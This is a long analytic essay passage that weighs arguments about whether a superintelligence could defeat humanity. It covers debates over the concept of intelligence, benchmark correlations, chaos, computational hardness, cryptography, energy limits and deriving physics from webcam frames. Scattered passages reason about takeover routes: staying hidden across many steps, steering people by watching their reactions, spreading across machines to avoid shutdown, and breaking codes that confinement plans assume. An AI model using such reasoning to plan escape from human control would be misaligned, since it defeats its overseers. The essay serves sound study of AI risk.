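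How much it matters that an argument doesn't say how a smarter system would win depends on what the argument is for. "We can't rule out that it would find a way to kill us" may be enough to justify not building something. It isn't enough for a confident prediction that everyone will die, and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for making that prediction without explaining how an AI could kill everyone. The chess analogy is their best answer, but they still need a basis for the probability they assign. An argument that doesn't specify how the AI would win is also hard to falsify. The weaker claim does little to support a safety plan, since few people would rely on a superintelligence to solve alignment just because nobody can rule out that it would.

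### Substitutes for a record

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as a historical example of people who turned relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance over others. The two sides had much the same brains, so a system with a better mind should do better still.

I doubt the example can support so strong a conclusion. The conquistadors had the same brains as the people they conquered, so their victories show what ships, steel and organisation can do, with a great deal of help from smallpox and local allies, and very little about the effect of extra intelligence. An AI would need its own equivalent of the ships. The conquistadors were also chosen as an example because they won, whereas a rating counts losses as well as wins.

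Another difficulty is that a struggle with humanity might happen only once. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an experiment with unequal chess games, argues that when the world is very uncertain, an advantage in intelligence matters only on average over a long time. A trained meteorologist who is far cleverer than a rival may still do no better at guessing the weather on one particular day next year.

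How much a small advantage matters depends on the structure of the contest. If the smarter side has a 55% chance of winning each round, it wins the majority of 101 independent rounds about 84% of the time. A modest edge could therefore become a large one in a conflict made up of many small contests over money, access and information. But if the system has to stay hidden throughout, and one slip ends the attempt, each extra step lowers its chance of success. A system with a 95% chance of success at each of 20 steps has only about a 36% chance of completing them all. Defenders can reply that a system with many copies might survive a slip and try again. The forecast still depends on details of the contest that the chess analogy was supposed to make unnecessary.

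### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, Alexander Kruel (2012), a blogger and critic of these arguments, objected to how people use the word "intelligence", adapting a complaint that Yudkowsky had made about "emergence". It is fine to say that a machine is thinking about how to put a list in order if you can go on to name the algorithm, such as quicksort. But people also say that an AI would have an advantage because of its intelligence, as if that explained the advantage. Kruel objected that this satisfies your curiosity without telling you anything or letting you make any new prediction.

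Kruel proposed two tests of whether the word "intelligence" adds anything to a prediction. The first is to delete the reference to it. The claim that an AI will "use its superhuman intelligence to" invent nanotechnology and so take over the world seems just as informative without the quoted words. The second is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". The claim that superhuman intelligence can use the internet to gain physical manipulators then becomes the claim that superhuman magic can do so, and Kruel asked whether the two claims fit different sets of outcomes.

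Kruel applied the deletion test to hopes as well as fears. His example was a friendly AI that uses its superhuman intelligence to extrapolate the "coherent volition" of humanity, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Deleting the reference to superhuman intelligence again removes nothing from the claim. Kruel preferred a version that named a procedure, showed it working on some of what individual people want, and gave reasons to think different people's wishes would converge.

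Scott Alexander, commenting on the post as Yvain, replied that "intelligent" explains things in the same way as "fast". If a cheetah wins a race because it is fast, we know it didn't win through a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. If General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, he didn't win through luck, greater numbers or better weapons. We could explain speed by muscles and intelligence by synapses, but an explanation doesn't have to start at the lowest level to be useful.

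I think this is right, but we can measure a cheetah's speed by timing it. Another commenter pointed out that a general's tactical ability is hard to measure except by making generals fight repeatedly. If a general wins four even battles, that may be luck, since one in sixteen equally matched generals would win all four by chance. Alexander answered that if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with, four wins make skill about 93% likely. (If a skilled general always wins, the exact figure is 16/17, or 94%.) This result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only one general in a hundred has that kind of skill, four straight wins raise the probability to just 14%. The commenter compared the problem to investment firms that start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the survivors.

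A further reply pointed out a flaw in the deletion test. The test works on Kruel's sentence because the sentence already says what the AI will do. Suppose the claim is instead that the AI will take over the world by doing something nobody can foresee. An AI could do countless unforeseeable things, but only a few would give it control of the world. We need the word "intelligence" to name the ability to find those few. This reply matters because the chess argument has the same form.

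The word "intelligence" isn't empty, but Kruel's objection in the comments that it is too vague for estimating how likely or how large an AI's advantage is still stands. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, treats intelligence as a label for a real phenomenon, since humans have received 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees none. It answers that a forest fire burns you whether or not you understand the chemistry. The fire example shows that something can be dangerous before anyone defines it. But people who fled forest fires before modern chemistry had seen how fires spread, so they could judge the danger.

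More recently, *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* revived Kruel's complaint. It argues that "superintelligence" doesn't coherently explain anything, and that researchers who use the word are describing the same kind of mind with better resources and faster execution. Even if that's true, it may not be very reassuring, since speed alone made Vinge's prisoner hard to confine.

### From dogs to people and beyond

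Alexander's other argument was that ability in many fields rises with intelligence. A dog would make a terrible general, even if someone read Clausewitz's *On War* to it. So would a chimpanzee and, to a lesser degree, a five-year-old. All three would also be bad at chess, mathematics, politics and cooking. Humans didn't evolve a separate faculty for submarine warfare, so something more general must explain why we beat dogs at all of these. Alexander saw no reason for the pattern to stop at the average human, and expected a superintelligence to beat us for the same reason we beat dogs.

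This is the closest thing to a rating record across many domains. The commenter who had doubted the generals replied that the returns to intelligence may flatten. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so someone with a complete solution on a computer could draw against Omega, an imaginary superintelligence, however intelligent Omega was. The commenter suggested that dealing with the world may be a little like this, and that doing it well may require a long but finite list of ordinary skills. A visitor from an Earth where people have twice our working memory and live to 140 might take over the world, the commenter wrote, or might briefly make the news and then achieve nothing further.

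The commenter also cited a reanalysis of one study of gifted people to suggest that very high IQ brings isolation, and another reader countered with research in which income kept rising with IQ to the top of the scale. Neither finding extends far beyond the human range. Chess programs kept improving long after they passed the world champion, but we can't infer from this how much room there is above the human level in running a country or winning a war.

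*Limits to Learning* questions the first step of the pattern, from animals to people. It draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes much of human success to culture, the knowledge that people accumulate and pass on. Crows, elephants, dolphins and other apes all seem to have reached similar limits, and humans went past them though they are genetically very close to the other apes. If culture made much of the difference, you can't extrapolate from dogs to humans to superintelligence on brainpower alone. *Limits to Learning* concludes that data fundamentally limits intelligence. However, an AI trained on human writing starts with a large share of our culture, and its copies can exchange what they learn much faster than people can.

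### Human feats that look like magic

Expertium (2025), in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, took on people who say that "intelligence is not magic" and therefore expect nothing very strange from AI. Expertium agrees that no intelligence can override the laws of physics, but argues that ordinary humans already do things most of us would think impossible:

- Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, correctly named Indonesia from a picture of blue sky.
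- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
- The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of windows.
- Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at once while blindfolded.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.

Readers criticized these examples. The Rainbolt video shows his best guesses, and he credits his skill largely to practice. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff, so the feat depended a lot on money and connections. Bank robbers surrounded by police often have good reason to surrender anyway. A camera can match Wiltshire and a chess program can match Carlsen, but owning both won't make you powerful.

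Expertium's examples establish the possibility premise for the feats themselves, because someone has done them. They are also a useful warning against treating your own astonishment as evidence. But each is a narrow skill, and a threat model usually needs one system to have several. One reader replied that AI is different because a single system might have every such skill at once and run as many copies of itself as it could afford. Another asked why we should expect that, since it assumes most of the conclusion. Expertium answered that language models already have above-average knowledge of many fields, so a model with more than one "magical" ability would be a straightforward extrapolation.

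### One quantity or many

A system's record at chess, coding and science is evidence of how it would do in a conflict if general intelligence is a single quantity that helps everywhere. If general intelligence is instead a collection of separate skills, we need a separate record for each skill.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a general advantage in making tools were enough to win across many industries, the team should have outcompeted everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large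 community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky's example was the human brain, which did "take over". He thought that brains succeeded where Engelbart failed because their gains did much more to increase the ability to make further gains. Neither example does much to settle the disagreement. Engelbart's team had better tools but ordinary brains, so its failure is weak evidence about better minds. The human takeover took a very long time and relied on people building on each other's discoveries, which is rather like the process Hanson described.

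AI benchmarks now give some direct evidence that a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in their scores.

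This pattern may be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models specialised for reasoning. The first figure is based on only eight models and the second on four, so the fall could be noise. Krakauer also warns that some of the correlation between benchmarks arises because later models are better at everything.

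Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains why the correlation is hard to interpret. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. Epoch found a slight hint of the contingent world in a second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. In the contingent world, a model's lead on the tasks its developers trained it for is little evidence of how it would do on other tasks. No developer trains a model to defeat a government, but developers do train models to plan, write software and find security flaws, and those skills could be much of what such a conflict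 requires.

These correlations also compare models with one another, but we want to forecast how models will compare with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts both on one scale but calls this "arguably quite objectionable", because some tasks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any way of combining so many goals and environments into one number is arbitrary. On their view, we can't infer broad ability from excellent results on one kind of task, or a lack of it from silly mistakes.

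Intelligence could still be a useful word without being a single thing. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares it to physical strength. People with strong arms usually have strong legs, because youth, testosterone and exercise affect both, so you can make a decent guess about who would win at leg presses from who won at arm-wrestling. But this works because human bodies are alike. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but it would probably lose a wrestling match.

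Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If Anyone Builds It* that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Their argument would then not depend on the dispute about general intelligence, but they would have to say which dimensions matter, and so say something about how the system would win.

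## Limits that no amount of intelligence removes

If a theorem or a law of physics rules out a task, the possibility premise is false, however intelligent the system is. Critics of superintelligence arguments have looked for such limits in chaos theory, computer science, cryptography and thermodynamics. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits, but others are only problems that nobody has solved yet, and AI has recently been solving many problems of that kind.

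### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If δ₀ is the error in your first measurement, the error after time *t* is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀·e^(λ*t*),

where λ is the rate of growth. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. Setting δ(*t*) equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

*t* = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀).

Precision appears only inside the logarithm, so even huge improvements in measurement extend a prediction only a little. If errors in the predicted position of a ball bouncing around a machine double every second, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per second. If you know the ball's position to a millimetre and can tolerate an error of a metre, you can predict its path for about 10 seconds. If you measure a million times more precisely, to a nanometre, you gain ln(10⁶)/ln 2, or about 20 more seconds. To predict the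 path for an hour, you would have to know the ball's position to about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁴ metres.

Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, nobody can know an object's position and momentum together with perfect precision. For a ball weighing ten grams, a rough calculation puts the smallest useful starting error near 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which limits prediction to about 53 seconds, however intelligent the observer is.

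All this follows from the equations. Whether a real system behaves like them is an empirical question, and the weather does. Heninger and Johnson report that atmospheric simulations have steadily become better at forecasting a few days ahead, but that after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on the location's historical climate. The 10-day limit reflects the models and instruments of 2023, so a superintelligence could probably forecast further ahead, though large gains in precision would still extend the forecast only a little. It could also still predict averages, just as we can predict that next July in Lisbon will be drier than next January. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably.

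Heninger and Johnson then apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and nobody knows which is true of the brain as a whole. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to "hack" a person and gain precise, long-term control, because it couldn't always predict how the person would respond to what it showed or told them.

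The inference from chaos is reasonable for *precise* control. A plan that depends on a particular guard saying a particular sentence three weeks from now may be beyond any planner. But manipulators rarely need such precision. A swindler who can't predict a victim's next thought can still succeed by watching the victim's reactions and adjusting. We therefore can't infer much from chaos about how persuasive an AI could be, which is mostly a question for experiments on persuasion.

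Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain would make it far more difficult, or perhaps impossible, to emulate a brain on an ordinary computer, because the model may have to track proteins or even atoms if errors at those scales grow large enough to matter. An emulation that only has to behave like *some* normal person could perhaps replace the chaotic details with random numbers. That wouldn't be enough for a plan that depends on predicting what one particular person would conclude after years of reflection. If the conclusion depends on atomic-scale noise, a superintelligence could at best give a range of conclusions the person might reach.

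### Problems that are too hard for any computer

Computer science also has impossibility theorems. Suppose somebody wrote a program *H* that could correctly determine whether any program eventually stops or runs forever. You could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *H* would be wrong about *D*, so no such *H* can exist. Computer scientists call the problem undecidable, and a faster computer can't solve it either. A generalisation, Rice's theorem, implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it would ever produce some forbidden output.

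This means that even a superintelligence could not take any AI and determine for certain whether it is safe. Proving that a particular AI is safe may still be possible. Programmers regularly prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with the proof in mind.

A much larger class of problems is solvable in principle but seems to take far too long. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. With 60 there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are much better methods than trying every route, but nobody has found one that is guaranteed to give the exact answer quickly for every map. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. This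 is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find.

Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory in its early days, thinks these problems put firm limits on superintelligence. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, complains that people who fear AI usually grant it godlike powers of computation and argue only about whether it could turn them into physical power. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, applies to every algorithm, however clever its inventor. Adams concludes that hard problems already constrain any AI, as they constrain us, and that engineers could use them to build further barriers.

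The most detailed reply, Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, is older. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, most important tasks are computationally hard, so any agent can solve only small cases of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain only slightly more from doing so, and have little long-run effect on the world. Gwern thinks every step is questionable or false.

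"Hard" here describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find the shortest route on every map, but that doesn't imply that the maps delivery companies use are hard to solve. People have solved a travelling-salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly. Most of the difficulty disappears if a tiny error is acceptable. By 2007, people had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

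Changing the problem also helps. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so its owners put barcodes on the floor. Protein folding is another case. Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Gwern is answering, used it as an example of a problem that would hold AI back, because some versions of it are exponentially hard. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of a great many natural proteins without needing a method that works for every conceivable chain of amino acids.

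Naam also calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The square root of 2 is about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2.) Gwern points out that this can't be right as it stands, because the AI could "design" an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. In Naam's more careful version, each unit of computing power yields a smaller improvement than the last, but the AI can still keep improving by getting more computers.

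Gwern answers the last links in the chain by arguing that small advantages can have large effects. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each extra neuron surely added less than the one before, yet humans still reached the moon. This example is weaker evidence, though, because culture may account for much of the difference between humans and cats.

Computational complexity is still a decent rule of thumb for how hard a problem is, as one commenter argued in a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Complexity no bar to AI*. If you hear that sorting a list takes about *n* log *n* steps, you can be fairly sure that sorting is easy, and if no fast method is known for simulating quantum mechanics, you can expect simulating it to be difficult. The commenter suggested looking at how hard it is to get an approximate answer in a typical case, which is a better guide than the worst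 case, though theorists have proved much less about it.

The same gap affects attempts to prove that AI itself is impossible. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, distinguishes among arguments that no program could perform a task, that every program would take too long, and that no program could learn the task from a feasible amount of data. Even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proved, often because worst-case theorems don't cover typical cases. For example, a 2024 paper offered a proof that systems like today's language models couldn't learn to produce human-level language. Guerzhoy found that it proves only that *some* functions are unlearnable, not that human language is one of them.

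### Codes that nobody has proved secure

Cryptographers, unlike delivery companies planning routes, deliberately look for difficult problems, and they need ones that are hard in almost every case. A superintelligence that has to break a code can't settle for an approximate answer or switch to an easier problem. Cryptography therefore looks like the best place to find a limit that applies to any intelligence.

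No amount of intelligence can break a correctly used one-time pad, but almost nobody uses one. Most other codes depend on a problem that people have tried and failed to solve. The owner of an RSA key, for example, picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone who can recover the primes can forge the owner's signature. According to a Scientific American article about a recent factoring record, finding the primes is difficult, but a child with a calculator could check them by division. Nobody has proved that finding them has to be difficult. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show this, because factoring may be easier than the hardest problems in NP.

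In November 2026, Google DeepMind showed how such a limit can move. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys. Keys of this size were already out of date, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

The agents made a real but modest improvement, reducing the computation needed by a factor of 3.5, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* ("Four billion queries for one forgery. AI tested the limits of RSA"). A device that answered a thousand queries a second would still take 46 days to answer four billion.

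Other results that year followed a similar pattern. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit RSA number, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. It was the second factoring record in 16 days, but RSA-2048 was still out of reach for ordinary computers.

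A December announcement was more serious. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data* (2026), unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed and weren't an immediate threat to the public, but they also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. They won't publish their methods (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026), so outsiders can't yet judge how far the weaknesses go.

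In April, Adams wrote that serious people were mostly not worried that strong AI would make cryptography obsolete. No theorem proved that the problems it relies on are hard. The evidence was largely that humans had failed to solve them, and that evidence has changed since April. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought in July that this could turn out well. He expected researchers to end up with more confidence in the problems that survive, unless AI undermines "all of our hard problems". Defenders can also respond to a small improvement in factoring by using longer keys, which takes little extra work.

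Appeals to superintelligence are therefore weak when they assume that every code will be broken, and so are plans to confine an AI that assume today's codes will stay secure. An attacker may also get around a code without breaking it, as with the one-time pad. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping cables and putting backdoors into software.

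### Energy and size

The second law of thermodynamics also limits computation. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer that never erased anything could avoid it in principle, but nobody has built a useful one.

Yudkowsky once estimated that the brain uses something like half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, known as Landauer's limit, which would leave enormous room for better machines. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Brain Efficiency*, arguing that Landauer's limit is the wrong comparison because it applies to bits that change slowly and often come out wrong. A reliable bit takes tens of times more energy, and moving it along a wire takes more still. A synapse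 also does something closer to a multiplication than to flipping one bit. Allowing for all this, Cannell concluded that the brain is close to the best that a conventional computer could do on the same power. If so, an AI couldn't become vastly more capable than a human brain just by redesigning itself to use the same energy better.

Cannell's estimate depends on contestable judgements about what a synapse does. If it is right, it limits how much thinking a system can do per watt, but a machine can use far more watts than a brain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, while a machine can be as large as a factory. A data centre that draws a billion watts uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its chips were a thousand times less efficient than neurons, it could do as much computing as 50,000 brains.

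Larger machines have longer internal delays because no signal travels faster than light. Light crosses a kilometre in about 3 microseconds, while a fast nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres. A factory-sized machine could therefore send a message from one end to the other in about 1/300 of the time a brain takes.

Cannell's argument counts more against threat models in which the system is small. A mind equal to thousands of experts would have difficulty hiding on a laptop if each expert's worth of thinking needed 20 watts. A system that needs a power station is easier to find and switch off, unless it can spread across many machines or persuade people to keep it running.

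Energy limits can also rule out one method of doing a task without ruling out the task. Shannon described two ways to play chess perfectly. The first, an exhaustive search, covers 10¹²⁰ variations. If each required erasing just one bit, the search would use about 10²⁹ times the energy in all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. The second, a dictionary of positions, has only about 10⁴³ entries. At one erased bit per entry, it would take around 3 × 10²² joules, or roughly 50 years of humanity's current energy use. To show that physics forbids a task, you have to show that every method needs too much energy, which complexity theorists can rarely do.

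### Whether the world is too complicated

A broader argument, based on both chaos and computational difficulty, is that extra intelligence stops helping after a certain point. Sotala reviews versions of it by Monica Anderson and by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher. As you look further ahead, the number of possibilities to consider grows exponentially, while errors in your data and models accumulate. Lawrence compares perfect intelligence to infinite precision in machining metal, which engineers can approach but never reach.

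Sotala tests the argument against research on human experts. Practice improves people's judgement only when their field has stable patterns and they find out quickly whether they were right. Experience therefore helps weather forecasters and chess masters much more than stockbrokers and intelligence analysts, who mostly don't have both advantages. Skill still helps in some highly uncertain fields, including poker and warfare, because good decisions reliably improve the odds. An AI would face the same conditions as human experts, so it could not learn patterns that don't exist, and where feedback is slow it would have to wait or run experiments.

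The best evidence that humans are well short of the limit comes from forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. According to an early draft of Sotala's review, the best of them, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They typically had no special expertise in the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts.

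If errors in political forecasts grew chaotically, doubling every 20 days, and ordinary forecasters had already been as accurate as their information allowed, then looking 200 days further ahead would have required starting information about a thousand times more precise (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The superforecasters didn't have information nearly that precise. They mostly made better use of facts that anyone could look up, so the ordinary forecasters must have been much less accurate than their information allowed.

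We can't extend that result very far. The organisers chose questions that would have clear answers fairly soon, and in Tetlock's earlier research experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In a passage that Sotala quotes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody in 1880 could have forecast that century in detail, and probably no intelligence could have.

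However, Sotala thinks a field's predictability can change. Weather forecasting relied largely on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. People also seem able to hold only about three causes in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, while computer models already handle thousands of variables. In the draft, Sotala concluded that the limits of prediction don't put "much of a meaningful upper bound" on AI. In the accepted version, Sotala claims only that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence despite those limits. The forecasting evidence supports this more careful claim, since it shows that it is possible to predict better than most people do, but not how much better than the best forecasters.

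### Planning around what nobody can predict

Many defenders would accept these limits but deny that they matter much. They say a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. Gwern cites a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who expected people to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

The ball whose errors double every second shows how this can work. If you measure its position once, to a millimetre, you lose track of it within about 10 seconds. But if you measure it ten times a second and give it a small push each time, an error grows by a factor of only 2^0.1, or about 1.07, between pushes. You can then keep the ball within a millimetre or two of any path it could naturally follow for as long as you keep pushing, without ever having to predict more than a tenth of a second ahead.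 The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts helps here, because it means small pushes are enough.

A planner can also rely on averages. If one person in a thousand would fall for a certain fraud, a criminal who writes to 10,000 people has a better than 99.99% chance of catching at least one, without knowing who it will be. The chaos argument is therefore weak evidence against threat models in general, because an attacker can look for a plan that needs only short forecasts or averages over many cases.

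Both methods have drawbacks. To steer something, a system has to keep observing it and acting on it, which is hard if the system is trying to stay hidden or if people have cut it off from the outside world. The 10,000 letters will also reach people who call the police. The argument from unpredictability therefore still counts against a threat model in which a long, secret plan has to work on the first attempt, without correction along the way.

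Opponents can also deliberately make themselves unpredictable. If you choose between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a die, a superintelligence that can't see or influence the die has exactly a one in three chance of beating you each round, the same as anyone else. This protects you only within the game, because a superintelligence trying hard enough to win would look for a way to affect the die or choose a different contest.

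The reply is less useful for defending proposed solutions, because they often depend on solving a specific problem. If a safety plan requires a proof that an arbitrary program is harmless, or an exact account of what one person would want after a century of thought, a clever planner can't avoid the limit by solving a different problem. People can sometimes redesign the plan so that it no longer needs the impossible part. They could require AI developers to write programs in a form that is easy to check, or build institutions that can correct their mistakes instead of trying to foresee all of them. But somebody has to work out the redesign, since that is what makes the plan feasible.

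Even for threats, the reply assumes that a suitable plan exists. Von Neumann made his remark in a lecture on the weather, around 1950. We still can't steer a hurricane, though forecasts have improved enormously since then.

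## Whether a superintelligence could invent science and technology by thought alone

Even when physical law allows a technology, someone has to find out how to make it. People have mostly done this by alternating between ideas and experiments, and experiments take time, equipment and other people's cooperation. A superintelligence that could skip most experiments would be far more dangerous and far more useful than one that had to wait for results. The discovery premise depends on how much a system could work out by thinking harder about evidence it already has.

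### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky famously claimed in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message" that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He allowed that Newton's mechanics might still be its leading hypothesis. The essay is built around a short story in which a civilisation of unusually clever people receives pictures from another universe, years apart, and works out a great deal about that universe from the first few.

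The third frame matters because two frames show only how fast the apple is moving. With three heights *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, taken a time Δ*t* apart, you can calculate an acceleration:

*a* = (*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / Δ*t*².

At 30 frames a second, a falling apple travels about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, a difference a webcam could easily detect.

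A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames show an acceleration but not its cause. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other. If you film two apples falling, they drop side by side and don't visibly move together, which looks like evidence against him. The attraction is there, but it is tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart,

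*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

which titotal rounds to 2 × 10⁻¹². A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times as hard. (The essay then understates the apples' acceleration about tenfold, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

Over three frames, the gravitational attraction between two apples would move each one about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres. If one pixel covers a millimetre, that is less than a ten-billionth of a pixel. Averaging over a million pixels might improve the precision a thousandfold, which is still far too little. Longer footage would show more movement, but two apples close together also disturb the air between them, which could push them together slightly. A system that didn't know about wind couldn't separate the two effects.

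Henry Cavendish separated them in 1798 by building equipment for the purpose. He hung small balls from a delicate balance near balls of about 160 kilograms and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. titotal concludes more generally that scientific deduction usually requires isolating one variable from the others, which rarely happens by accident in ordinary video.

Several other theories fit the same three frames. The ground might push or pull on everything equally. Objects might have some invisible property, like electric charge, that draws them down. Or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation looks extravagant by comparison, because it requires an object out of shot about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. Even a system that guessed this couldn't confirm that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, since the Earth's pull changes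 by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height.

Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity is harder still. Their predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion. Astronomers found the difference in Mercury's orbit, which turns by 43 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the edge of the Sun.

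One of these rival theories, the accelerating spaceship, helps Yudkowsky's argument more than it seems to. Einstein began from the observation that someone in a closed box can't tell, by watching things fall, whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through space. A system that took the spaceship theory seriously would have had the idea that general relativity started from. But Einstein also had special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time, which drew on decades of experiments with electricity and light.

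### How much a picture can tell you

Readers who defended Yudkowsky thought titotal had imagined a clever human doing a physics exercise. They suggested starting instead from an ideal reasoner such as AIXI, which favours shorter programs. One of them guessed that the equations of general relativity and quantum physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold a couple of megabytes. The images would then contain about two thousand times as much information as the equations.

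This comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the information has to bear on the question. Let *G* be a program for general relativity and *C* a program in which things simply accelerate downwards at a constant rate, with lengths ℓ(*G*) and ℓ(*C*) in bits. After seeing data *D*, the ideal reasoner's odds are

*P*(*G* | *D*) / *P*(*C* | *D*) = 2^(−(ℓ(*G*) − ℓ(*C*))) × *P*(*D* | *G*) / *P*(*D* | *C*).

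The first factor is the advantage of the shorter program, and the second measures how much better *G* predicted the data. If both programs predict the frames equally well, the second factor is 1, however much data the frames contain. So if *G* is 1,000 bits longer than *C*, it is about 10³⁰¹ times less likely both before and after the frames are observed.

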